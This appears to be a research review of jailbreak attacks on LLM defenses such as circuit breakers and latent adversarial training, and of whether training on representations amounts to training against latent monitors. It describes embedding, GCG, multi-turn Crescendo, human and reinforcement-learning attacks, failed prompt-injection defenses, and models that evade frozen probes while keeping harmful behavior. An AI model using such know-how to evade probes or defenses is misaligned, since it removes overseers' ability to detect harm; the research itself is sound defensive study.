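The embedding attack requires access to the model's weights. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported for this attack suspiciously low. Research on image classifiers suggests that an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit should always succeed, so a low rate probably means the attack isn't working properly. Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack, did no further tuning, and kept the original evaluation script. The table gives success rates in percent.

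| Version of the embedding attack | Llama-3 with RR | Mistral with RR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 15.7 |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 51.7 | 57.2 |
| The same, with 20 responses per request | 100 | 100 |

The original optimizer worked well only when its step size suited the problem, so Schwinn and Geisler replaced it with one less sensitive to step size. The original attack also started from a string of one repeated letter. The model would produce the compliant opening that the attack aimed for but then keep repeating that letter, which counted as a successful defense. Starting from a meaningful sentence fixed this problem.

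The third change affects what the 100% figure means. The attack ran in many small steps, and Schwinn and Geisler collected 20 responses to each request along the way, counting a success if any of them was harmful. If each response independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. So the 100% figure means that an attacker willing to read 20 responses would get an answer to every request, not that the defense failed on every response.

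HarmBench's classifier labeled the responses. It can wrongly count a compliant opening followed by gibberish as a success. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses by hand and found one false success, for a request that other responses had answered properly. They also found three harmful responses among 20 that the classifier had labeled harmless. This small sample gives no sign that the classifier inflated the result.

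The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, so models with circuit breakers were no more vulnerable to it than these three. But circuit breakers didn't provide the protection against this attack that the first test had suggested.

### Attacks that aim for a different answer

The independent team that found the rise in over-refusal in July 2024 noticed that the original attacks that optimized a prompt all tried to make the model begin with a stock phrase of agreement. The team tried other openings, and the fourth, which was tailored to the particular request, worked on the public Llama-3 model with circuit breakers.

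The team had tested only one request, and another researcher objected that choosing the opening and measuring success on the same request is weak evidence of how vulnerable the model is in general. The team replied that a single case is informative when the claim is about the worst case. They also broke the model with a prompt chosen to make its activations resemble those of a copy they had trained to be toxic. An attacker would need the weights to find such a prompt but could then send it as ordinary text. Neither test produced a success rate.

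*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) changes the objective that GCG optimizes. GCG looks for text that makes the model likely to begin its reply with a fixed opening, while the REINFORCE version rewards text according to how harmful the model's actual replies are. Suppose one prompt produces the fixed opening 90% of the time but a harmful answer only 2% of the time, because the reply usually collapses. Another produces that opening 10% of the time but a harmful answer with different wording 40% of the time. GCG would choose the first prompt and REINFORCE the second.

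Against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded 2% of the time with its standard objective and 23% with the REINFORCE objective. Both versions need the model's weights. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* also notes that the model often began to stutter late in its replies, so some successes may have been less useful to an attacker than the rate implies. Even so, much of the apparent protection against GCG came from a mismatch between its standard objective and the attacker's goal.

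### People with a chat window

All of these attacks use the weights at some point, but Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers only a chat interface. They could hold a conversation of any length and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, but they couldn't see activations or write the start of a reply. Up to three testers could try each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had 30 minutes per request.

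A jailbreak counted only if the tester, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful. For comparison, the team ran six automated attacks at their default settings, each limited to a single message. All the models derive from Llama-3-8B. For Cygnet, the team used the automated-attack results that Zou and colleagues had published.

| Measure | RR | LAT | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, the most successful automated attack (%) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
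| Any of the automated attacks (%) | 8.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Human testers (%) | 51.7 | 75.4 | 70.4 |
| Average time for a successful human attack (minutes) | 13.9 | 17.3 | 16.5 |

Li and colleagues point out that the human and automated rates aren't strictly comparable, because the people had more messages and more freedom. But this doesn't affect the main finding that people with no special access got answers to more than half of the requests from every model. The rates are probably conservative, since GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the successes against RR that human reviewers had approved.

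Cygnet had looked safer than RR in automated tests but was easier for people to break. Automated scores therefore don't even rank defenses reliably.

This is also the clearest test of LAT against input attacks, and LAT did worse than RR. Both did better than DERTA, which trains only on the model's text. Human testers broke DERTA 87.9% of the time, and automated attacks broke it 68.3% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't have the testers attack the original Llama-3, so these results don't show how much protection RR and LAT added.

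The testers reported that RR started producing gibberish at particular words, sometimes in harmless conversations, and that they often broke it by avoiding those words. LAT instead cut off harmful answers partway through and then kept refusing, even when the next question was harmless. One tester thought LAT was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama-3, while others ranked it among the hardest models they had worked with.

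About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message. People also did better than automated attacks on a Llama-3 model that had undergone RMU unlearning. On 43 biosecurity questions, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, although this took 240 hours of work.

### Why conversations get past circuit breakers

Li and colleagues relied on skilled people, but software can run similar attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo, an attack that needs only chat access. It starts with harmless questions and moves gradually toward the harmful one by building on the model's own replies. One language model wrote the messages, and another judged the replies against written criteria. The researchers ran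 20 attacks for each of ten harmful goals, with at most ten turns per conversation.

Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original Llama-3-8B and 54.2% against the public circuit-breaker version. With at most 200 runs per model, that ten-point gap is only about twice its standard error. Some runs evidently dropped out, because many of the rates for single goals aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 completed runs per goal. The effect varied widely by goal. Circuit breakers cut the success rate for Molotov cocktail instructions from 55.6% to 7.1%, but the rate for converting a firearm to automatic fire rose from 52.9% to 62.5%.

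To find out why the attack works, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. They kept the model's final harmful answer the same and varied how much of the earlier conversation came before it. They then classified the activations at each token of that answer, using probes trained to distinguish the harmful text in the circuit-breaker set from the harmless text in the retain set. The probes were at least 99.7% accurate on new examples.

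As the team included more of the conversation before the same answer, the probes classified a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. In most cases, adding just one earlier exchange reduced the share sharply. When the team replaced the conversation with a direct request, the share rose again. Presenting the whole conversation as a single message made almost no difference, so the content before the answer seems to matter more than the number of turns.

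The same words produced different activations depending on what came before them. This contradicts a central claim in the case for circuit breakers, that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that elicited it. Circuit breakers learn to disrupt the activations that harmful text has after a direct request or with no request at all. If a conversation leads to the same text through different activations, the defense may not respond.

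The evidence for this explanation has gaps. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other difference between conversations and the training examples, rather than the model's representation of harm. They also examined only successful attacks. Comparing these with failed Crescendo conversations would show whether harmless-looking activations predict success.

### An attacker that learns from each reply

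The most damaging result for circuit breakers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They argue that developers usually test defenses against old jailbreaks or generic algorithms with small budgets, and that neither shows what a determined attacker could do. They attacked 12 published defenses with methods adapted to each one.

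The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning. An attacking model proposed a prompt, received the defended model's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 separate sessions for each request, and training updated the attacking model's weights to make successful strategies more likely. The attack needed access only to the defended model's replies, not its weights. On HarmBench requests, it reached an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand to confirm that they hadn't just fooled the scoring system.

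Most of the other defenses deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. They failed too:

| Kind of defense | Defenses | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training | StruQ, Meta SecAlign | Every case tested for StruQ, 96% for Meta SecAlign |
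| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON if the attacker knew how it worked; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks. The argument against static tests is based on such gaps. A developer who knows which attacks a benchmark contains can, deliberately or not, design a defense that stops them, but a real attacker chooses attacks that the defense doesn't stop.

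Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, and say these defenses fail because such training doesn't generalize. That explanation fits StruQ better, since RR's training data includes no jailbreaks. RR more likely fails because, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the harmful answers in its training data don't cover all the activations an attack can produce.

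They make an exception for adversarial training that searches for new attacks during training, which they say has given real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack it searched for. LAT wasn't among the 12 defenses, but it does search for attacks during training. It searches only for limited changes to activations on short harmful requests, and a long conversation can move the model's activations well outside that range. Human testers' 75.4% success rate against LAT is consistent with this.

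The 100% figure is harder to interpret because the attacker gets many attempts, as was the case for Schwinn and Geisler. Thirty-two sessions of five rounds allow 160 tries at each request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 replies to each harmful request, leaving the wording unchanged. This succeeded on half of the requests, as scored by a language model. Some of the success of any attack with many attempts may therefore come from repetition. Sending each plain request 160 times to the model with circuit breakers would be a useful control.

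Nguyen and colleagues also show that the measured success rate depends heavily on how responses are judged. Attacks that use languages with little training data had an average success rate of 96.0% when a program looked for certain keywords and 2.7% when a language model assessed the content. The success rates of 51.7%, 54.2% and 100% found for circuit breakers are therefore not directly comparable, though each is far above the single-digit rates that automated attacks had produced.

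### Automating the search for attacks

Adapting an attack to each defense used to take expert time, which was one reason developers relied on standard attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents such as Claude Code did this work. They were given a library of more than 30 published attacks and a fixed computing budget, and they repeatedly wrote and tested new versions. The attacks require access to the target model's weights.

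One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing attack got it to pass 47.5% of 40 harmful requests as safe, and the agents' best attack raised this to 80%. The other target was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which the attacks had to make output a particular word instead of following the user's instruction. The agents' attack succeeded on all 50 instructions tested, while the best existing method, after automatic tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their attack on three unrelated models, using random strings of tokens as the target outputs.

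Neither target uses circuit breakers or LAT, so these results don't give new success rates against either defense. But the results do weaken the excuse that adaptive testing is too expensive. The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas. *Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least withstand this kind of search before its developers call it robust.

### Is the attacker's access realistic?

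Zou and colleagues had called embedding attacks unrealistically strong from the start, and Schwinn and Geisler agree for closed models. The attack is possible on open-weight models, but anyone with the weights can also fine-tune or abliterate the model, which is often easier. The embedding result therefore matters mainly as a check on the evaluation. If an attack that ought to succeed every time succeeds only 9.6% of the time, the other figures from the same test should be rechecked.

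This reply doesn't help against attacks that use only text. The human testers and Crescendo needed only a chat window, and the reinforcement-learning attack needed only the model's replies. That last attack is still harder to carry out than this makes it sound, because the team used an attacking model without safety training and sent a large number of harmful requests. A company that hosts a model can limit requests or close the account of someone who does this. Li and colleagues suggest rate limits as a possible defense but didn't test them.

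A better argument for the defenses is that making attacks harder is useful even if some still work. The researcher who criticized the single-request test made this point, arguing that a defense should be judged by how much work it adds for the attacker.

Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of conversations with the original Llama-3 and 54.2% of those with the circuit-breaker version. If each conversation has the same chance of success, an attacker needs an average of roughly 1.6 conversations to break the original and 1.8 to break the version with circuit breakers, an increase of 18%. For the Molotov cocktail request, the average rises from 1.8 to about 14, almost eight times as many. For the firearm request, it falls slightly. Circuit breakers can therefore seriously hinder one request and not hinder another at all, so an attacker who wants several kinds of help will find requests that the defense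 doesn't hinder.

Nasr and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive doesn't make a defense secure unless the expense is enormous. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure in the way encryption is. This is the right standard for stopping a well-funded group seeking help with a weapon, because such a group needs to succeed only once. It is too strict for everyday misuse, since few people would rent a cluster to get a phishing email.

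Developers who defend a method because it makes attacks take more compute should measure the increase. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) does this for a rebuilt jailbreak detector that reads activations. It reports that an attacker who fully knew the detector's design succeeded only 7% of the time and used 13 times as much compute. The first tests of circuit breakers and LAT reported success rates at fixed budgets, which don't show how much more compute an attacker would need.

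### Which claims survive?

The claim that these defenses protect against fixed attacks holds up well. Li and colleagues, who had no stake in either defense, found low success rates for automated attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) used a model to generate large numbers of nonsense suffixes to append to requests. Against a Llama-2-7B with circuit breakers, the suffixes succeeded on none of 100 test requests and on 10 of 520 in a larger set. This protection is useful for a service that mostly faces people copying jailbreaks from the internet.

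People, scripted conversations and learning algorithms have all broken circuit breakers, contradicting the claim that they protect against adaptive attacks. There is less evidence against LAT, but the human tests are strong evidence, and CodeChameleon, which hides requests in code, got past it almost as often as it got past the original models. Later versions of both methods, such as the triplet loss and target-free LAT, resist the standard attacks better, but the tests with human attackers and learning algorithms covered only the earlier versions.

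The remaining option is to use these defenses as one layer among several. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons, including one of 19 attacks against 9 defenses, found that no single defense was best everywhere, and that researchers had hardly studied combinations systematically. Nasr and colleagues are skeptical of simply stacking detectors because their attacks got past several at once, but they accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attackers.

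How much protection a second defense adds depends on whether it fails on the same inputs as the first. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of Crescendo conversations and circuit breakers let 54.2% through. If the failures are independent, 5.4% get past both. If every conversation the classifier misses also gets past the circuit breakers, adding them leaves the rate at 10%. A probe that reads the same model's activations is especially likely to share the circuit breakers' failures, because the successful conversations were the ones in which those activations looked harmless.

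## Is training on harmful representations the same as training against a latent monitor?

If a probe and a circuit breaker fail on the same inputs, they are probably responding to some of the same activations. If circuit-breaker training teaches a model to avoid the activations that auditors' probes respond to, it protects against jailbreaks but reduces developers' ability to monitor the model's internals. Whether a training method has this effect depends on what its loss rewards, so the answer differs between methods.

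### The explicit case

Training against a monitor means changing a model's weights so that the monitor's score falls. The most direct way is to add the score to the loss:

L = L_task + λD(h)

L_task rewards whatever the developer wants the model to do. D is a detector that gives the activation h a higher score when it finds more of an unwanted property, and λ sets how much that score counts. The monitor only observes when λ is zero, but training lowers the score when λ is positive. The formula doesn't determine how training lowers it.

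*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a loss of this kind. For a single probe, the penalty on each token is

max(0, 1 + z(h))

where z is the probe's score, and a positive z means that the token counts as harmful or dishonest. The penalty reaches zero once z falls to −1, wherever the activation ends up. A second term keeps the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original model's.

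The model writes its own answers during this training, and the penalty applies to the activations on those answers. The model can therefore lower the penalty by writing something harmless or by writing the same harmful text with different activations. Models trained against a frozen probe changed their activations and kept the harmful behavior.

The paper describes rerouting, LAT and refusal-direction ablation as related ways of training on a model's representations and presents probe penalties as a separate line of work, but it gives no argument for this division.

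### Four tests

Four questions help to decide how closely another method matches the explicit case:

1. Does the loss read something that tracks the unwanted concept?
2. Does the loss reward lowering it?
3. Can the model lower it and keep the unwanted behavior?
4. Do auditors later use the same signal for oversight?

Training with a loss that measures a concept in the model's activations and rewards lowering it has the same form as training explicitly against a latent monitor. This does damage only if the behavior can persist after the representation changes and someone is relying on that measurement to detect it.

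The hardest question to answer is whether the behavior survives training. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) call an activation obfuscated when it scores low on a monitor even though the property the monitor is meant to detect is clearly present. They argue that models can represent a concept and carry out a behavior using many different activations. If so, the behavior can usually survive in principle, and the outcome depends on whether training favors preserving it.

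The table applies the first three tests to each method. The fourth depends on what auditors do, so it can't be answered from a formula. The tests and most of the answers are inferences from the published losses, not claims by the methods' developers.

| Method | Reads the concept? | Rewards lowering it? | Can the behavior survive? | The answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing; this is the explicit case |
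| Rerouting | Yes, through the choice of text | Yes | Possibly, but the loss doesn't reward it | Survival of the behavior |
| RMU | Yes, through the choice of text | Yes | The knowledge can, at least in part | Survival of the knowledge |
| LAT | No | No | The loss penalizes it | The lack of a detector |
| ReFAT | Yes, in order to remove it | No | The loss penalizes it | The lack of a reward for lowering it |
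| INSEP | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but the loss penalizes it | Which probes auditors use |

### Rerouting as a detector penalty

Rerouting compares the trained model's activation h′ with the original model's activation h on the same token. Its loss on harmful text is equivalent to

D(h′) = ReLU( w·h′ / ‖h′‖ ), with w = h/‖h‖

This is a linear probe with no constant term, applied to an activation scaled to length 1. The probe's weights are the original model's activation, so each token of the training text has its own probe. Rerouting therefore has the same form as training against a very large number of monitors.

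These monitors, though, measure resemblance to the original model rather than harm. Before rerouting training, a copy of the model would get the maximum score of 1 even on a cake recipe. Only the choice of text connects the score to harm, because the developer penalizes resemblance on the circuit-breaker set and rewards it on the retain set. Rerouting passes the first test to the extent that those two sets capture the difference between harmful and harmless text.

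The target also matters for the second test. Zou and colleagues suggest, as future work, sending harmful activations toward the refusal direction or the embedding of the end-of-text token. If the target were the refusal direction, a monitor that reads this direction would score harmful text higher after training.

Unlike the explicit case, rerouting trains on harmful answers that the developer supplies. Since the model doesn't write these answers, it can't lower its loss by writing better ones. It can only change how it represents the same text, which is the change that auditors worry about. Taken alone, this difference would make rerouting look worse than a probe penalty.

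But rerouting never rewards the model for producing the harmful text, because the loss has no term for predicting the next word of a harmful answer. The rerouting term also uses activations only from layers 10 and 20, so it sends no gradient to the weights above layer 20. Those later layers used to turn the old activations into a harmful answer, and the rerouting term doesn't train them to do the same with the new ones. We would therefore expect gibberish, which models with circuit breakers often produce.

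### What happens to an old probe

In the earlier example, rerouting moved the harmful text's activation from (4, 3) to (−6, 8). Suppose an auditor has a probe with w = (1, 0) that flags any reading above 2, and some harmless text has the activation (1, 4). The probe reads only the first coordinate, so before rerouting it flags the harmful text at 4 and passes the harmless text at 1.

The table shows four places where the harmful text's activation could end up after training. The probe penalty uses the formula above, with z equal to the reading minus 2.

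| Activation on the harmful text | Old probe's reading | Probe penalty | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), unchanged | 4, flagged | 3 | 1 |
| (3, −4) | 3, flagged | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 4), the same as the harmless text | 1, not flagged | 0 | 0.78 |
| (−6, 8) | −6, not flagged | 0 | 0 |

The two losses reward different changes to the representation. Moving it to (3, −4) fully satisfies the rerouting loss, but the old probe still flags the text. The probe penalty is satisfied by moving it to (1, 4), among the representations of harmless text, but the rerouting loss would still be above zero because (1, 4) points in much the same direction as (4, 3).

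At (−6, 8) both losses are zero, and an auditor who kept using the old probe would miss the harmful text. But a refit probe could still separate the two texts. With weights of (−1, 0), it would score the harmful text 6 and the harmless one −1, a gap of 7 compared with 3 before training.

One reason to expect a refit probe to work is that rerouting has to move the activations on harmful text and leave those on harmless text in place. A model can do this only if it distinguishes the two before making the change. The layers before the change should therefore contain some trace of the difference, at least for text like the training data.

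The distinction between harmful and harmless text doesn't have to survive in the layers after the change. If the harmless text had the activation (−3, 4), which is at right angles to (4, 3), training could move the harmful text's activation to the same point without increasing the loss. A probe refit at that layer would then fail too. The retain loss holds harmless activations in place but doesn't stop harmful ones from moving to the same point.

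A probe that no longer fires misses harmful behavior only if the model still writes harmful text. Suppose the later layers continue a harmful answer when (0.8, 0.6)·h is above 3. At h = (4, 3) the value is 5, so the answer continues. Moving h to (−6, 8) lowers the value to 0, so the answer breaks down. To restore the answer, the later layers would have to use a different direction, such as (−0.6, 0.8), which gives 10 at the new position.

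Rerouting could therefore hide harmful behavior only if some other training led the later layers to use the moved activations. The auditor would also have to rely on an outdated probe, or a refit one that couldn't tell the new activations from harmless ones.

### RMU and knowledge that survives

RMU moves activations on hazardous text toward a fixed target, c·u. With u = (−0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (−6, 8), the same point as in the rerouting example. Multiplying out the loss gives

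‖h′ − c·u‖² = ‖h′‖² − 2c(u·h′) + c²

Only the term u·h′ depends on direction, and u is random, so the formula itself contains no information about the concept. As with rerouting, the link to the concept comes from the choice of text.

Unlike rerouting, RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous texts toward the same point. A refit probe should therefore easily distinguish hazardous subjects from ordinary ones. But it should do poorly at identifying which answer to a hazardous question the model represents as true, because different facts end up with nearly the same activation. RMU could therefore make hazardous topics easier to monitor while making it harder to detect what the model has learned about them.

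A model can retain knowledge that a probe can't find and that the model doesn't show in normal use. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports recovering all of the hazardous knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU when the original model was available for comparison. With only the unlearned model, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions still rose to 54.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. This matters much more to an auditor assessing what the model could do in the wrong hands than to one assessing how it usually behaves.

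### LAT has no detector to evade

Circuit breakers apply a loss directly to activations, but the usual form of LAT does not, although Bailey and colleagues describe both this way. The loss that Sheshadri and colleagues use for LAT depends only on the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer, so it includes no activation-based score that the model could learn to lower.

LAT may even raise a monitor's score. In the earlier linear example, the model withstood a stronger adversary by moving its activation on a harmful request further along the refusal direction. A probe that read the same direction would then detect the request more easily. A real model could also adapt by using directions that the probe doesn't cover, so the score might stay the same or drift.

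Such drift could make an old probe unreliable, as can any training that changes activations, including ordinary refusal training. But LAT doesn't reward the model for evading the probe. It also penalizes harmful answers from every nearby state the adversary finds, which leaves fewer states from which the model could misbehave undetected.

The answer changes when developers combine LAT with a loss on activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues did when they added LAT to RMU. The combined method keeps RMU's loss on hazardous text, so the concerns about RMU also apply to it.

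### Removing the refusal direction and hiding it

Yu and colleagues describe the refusal direction as a linear predictor of how harmful a request is. A monitor could easily use the same quantity, but ReFAT doesn't reward the model for lowering it. When training removes the direction r, the activations x and x + k·r become identical for any number k, so the loss doesn't depend on the component along r. With r = (0, 0, 1), for example, both (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, −3) become (2, 1, 0).

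In the other training passes, ReFAT leaves the refusal direction in place and rewards refusal as usual. Adding this direction tends to cause refusals, so training in these passes favors keeping or strengthening the signal.

ReFAT could still make the refusal direction less useful for predicting behavior. When Yu and colleagues removed that direction from the hardened Llama-3, the model would often open in the same friendly tone as the original and then decline or explain what was wrong with the request, so something else was now producing the refusal. An auditor who monitored only the refusal direction might wrongly predict that such a model would comply, but this mistake would not hide harmful behavior.

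INSEP is much closer to the explicit case because its loss directly trains the model to defeat a difference-in-means probe. The hardened Llama-3.2-1B is a real instance of the old-probe example, since a different linear direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

INSEP also trains the model to keep refusing, so it doesn't reward the model for hiding harmful behavior. Its effect on oversight depends on whether auditors use the difference in means or refit a probe that accounts for the spread of the activations. Refusal-direction defenses that hide the direction are a bigger concern for auditors than those that encode refusal redundantly.

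### The same data used for probes and for rerouting

Zou and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on whether the data used for rerouting can also train a usable detector. They trained probes to distinguish activations on the circuit-breaker set from activations on the retain set, then used the probes to monitor replies instead of changing the model. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the reply and substituted a refusal. They tried a linear probe and a small MLP with two hidden layers.

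The researchers set each probe's threshold so that the probe blocked about as many harmless WildChat requests as rerouting did. The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, across five settings: direct requests, handwritten jailbreaks, TAP, GCG and an attack on the input embeddings.

| Defense | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6 | 80.6 |
| With linear probe | 9.0 | 19.0 |
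| With MLP probe | 6.8 | 14.3 |
| With rerouting | 3.1 | 11.2 |

A probe built from the same text stops most of the attacks that rerouting stops. This supports the answer to the first test, because the two sets of text evidently define a signal that tracks harmful output, which a developer can use to monitor the model or to change it.

Rerouting did better on average, although the MLP probe beat it on Mistral against handwritten jailbreaks (5.2% vs. 6.8%) and embedding attacks (13.0% vs. 15.7%). Zou and colleagues warn that the probes faced a weaker test, because the attackers didn't know about the probe or optimize against it. GCG and the embedding attack work on the model itself, so they were already optimizing against rerouting. The probes' results therefore probably overstate their robustness. Rerouting's results don't show how it would fare against a determined attacker either, since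 later attacks succeeded far more often.

The gap doesn't show that rerouting uses a different kind of signal, because rerouting trains adapters throughout much of the model, while a linear probe trains only one weight per activation dimension, plus a constant. An outside researcher had given a 70% chance that probes would match rerouting when trained on the same data, and he conceded that he was wrong after seeing these results. He still expected probes to match rerouting if developers tuned them as carefully. A fairer comparison would give the probe the same adapters as rerouting, but when he briefly tried a classifier with adapters, it did worse than the linear probe.

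### Does the model contain its own detector?

The same researcher had proposed an explanation of how circuit breakers work, in which the model classifies the text and then disrupts its own activations if the text counts as harmful. A simple version of this idea is

h′ = h + s·v

where s is the output of an internal detector, between 0 and 1, and v is a disruptive shift. With v = (−10, 5), the harmful text at (4, 3) moves to (−6, 8) when s is 1. Harmless text stays where it is, because s is 0. If an attack makes harmful text look harmless to this detector, s is 0 again and the answer continues as if the model had no circuit breakers.

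Bailey and colleagues found that successful attacks on models trained with circuit breakers or LAT often also evaded separately trained detectors, which suggests that the models contain an implicit detector. The conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied also made harmful answers look less harmful to probes, which fits this pattern.

The evidence is indirect because none of these studies isolated the internal detector and showed that switching it off makes the model give the harmful answer. An attack might also change the activations so much that the circuit breakers and the outside detectors fail for unrelated reasons. Some of the outside detectors still worked.

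If the explanation is right, rerouting would train the model to use a monitor, which is nearly the opposite of training it to evade one. The model's internal detector has to recognize the harmful text for the loss to fall. Oversight would be weaker if an outside probe relied on the same features as the internal detector, because the probe would tend to miss the same attacks.

### The case for yes and the case for no

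One argument for treating rerouting as training against a monitor is that its loss effectively penalizes representations a detector would flag. The loss also rewards the model for representing the same harmful text differently, so a probe fitted before training can stop detecting that text. An auditor therefore learns very little when such a probe finds nothing harmful in the trained model.

The argument is stronger for uses that developers have proposed but not yet tested in this work. Zou and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers could reduce dishonesty or power-seeking, perhaps just by changing the circuit-breaker set. Suppose a developer does this while also using reinforcement learning on tasks where dishonest answers sometimes score higher. L_task then rewards dishonesty, while the rerouting term penalizes the activations that go with it. This combined loss fully matches the explicit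 case of training against a latent monitor, and the model could do best by staying dishonest and changing its activations so they no longer resemble the old ones. Auditors also particularly want probes for dishonesty, because the text alone may not reveal it.

The argument against equating the two is that the published method doesn't reward harmful output, so training puts no pressure on the model to rebuild the behavior around its new activations. When the breakers trip, the model usually refuses or produces obvious gibberish, and neither hides anything from an auditor. Zou and colleagues also propose fitting a probe to detect when the breakers have tripped, so that the system can stop the reply and explain why. The probe would give auditors a new signal to replace the one they lost.

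For circuit breakers as Zou and colleagues trained them, the case against equating the two kinds of training is more convincing, because the training lasts only 150 steps, the harmful text is fixed, and no task reward encourages harmful behavior. Auditors should still discard probes fitted before the training and test new ones on the finished model. The case for equating them becomes more convincing if developers keep training the model on rewarded tasks during or after rerouting, because those rewards can teach the later layers to use the moved activations. To tell which case applies, an auditor needs the model's full training history as well as the rerouting loss formula.

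## What happens when a model is trained against an explicit probe?

A loss formula shows what training rewards, but not how a model will lower the loss. To test this, several research groups put the score of a probe or lie detector into the training signal, then checked how the model behaved and what a probe could still read from its activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, has the most informative experiment because it trains the same models against both fixed probes and probes updated as the model changes.

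### The training loop

The harmfulness experiments needed models that comply with harmful requests, so the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which never had much of a refusal mechanism, and an abliterated Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public data set. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

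At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probes scored every token of those answers. Researchers call such text on-policy, because the model in training writes it. The loss was

L = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(h)) + β·KL

where zₖ is the score from probe k. The first term is the earlier probe penalty, with its margin of 1, added up over all the probes. The KL term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary conversations close to the original model's. The training included no example refusals, so the probes were the only source of pressure toward safety.

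The experiment compared three ways of handling the probes. A frozen probe never changed. An updated probe was trained a little further after each change to the model. In the third version, the researchers replaced the probe after each change with a new one trained from scratch. The updated and replacement probes both learned from the original labeled answers, run through the current model.

### Frozen probes lost track of the harm

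With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the answers still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. This happened with both models and every type of probe. The table gives StrongREJECT scores on 40 other harmful requests. The scores come from the training step that worked best on a separate benchmark while keeping at least 95% of the model's general ability.

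| Model and probes | Before training | Frozen | Updated | New probe each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its standard refusal training intact, scored 0.09. The best probe-trained version was about as safe on direct requests, but the version with one updated linear probe was not.

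The models evaded the frozen probes because their activations for harmful and harmless answers moved in the same direction, until even the harmful ones were on the harmless side of the fixed boundary. The two groups stayed just as easy to tell apart. The updated probes turned by up to about 90° during training.

The probe from the earlier example, which subtracts 2 from an activation's first coordinate, shows why updating the probe matters. It gives the harmful text at (4, 3) a score of 2 and a penalty of 3. The harmless text at (1, 4) scores −1 and has no penalty. If training moves every activation three units to the left, the harmful text moves to (1, 3), scores −1 and has no penalty, although it is as far from the harmless text as before. A probe fitted to the moved activations could multiply the first coordinate by 2/3 and add 1/3. It would score the harmful text 1 and the harmless text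 −1, so the harmful text would again have a penalty, now of 2.

Shifting all its activations again would not help the model, because the probe's next update would adjust to the shift. To keep the penalty low, the model has to write answers whose activations resemble those on the labeled harmless answers. It can do that by writing something harmless. It could also represent the labeled harmful and harmless answers alike, so that no probe could separate them. Refitting a probe tests whether that happened.

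### What the models wrote instead

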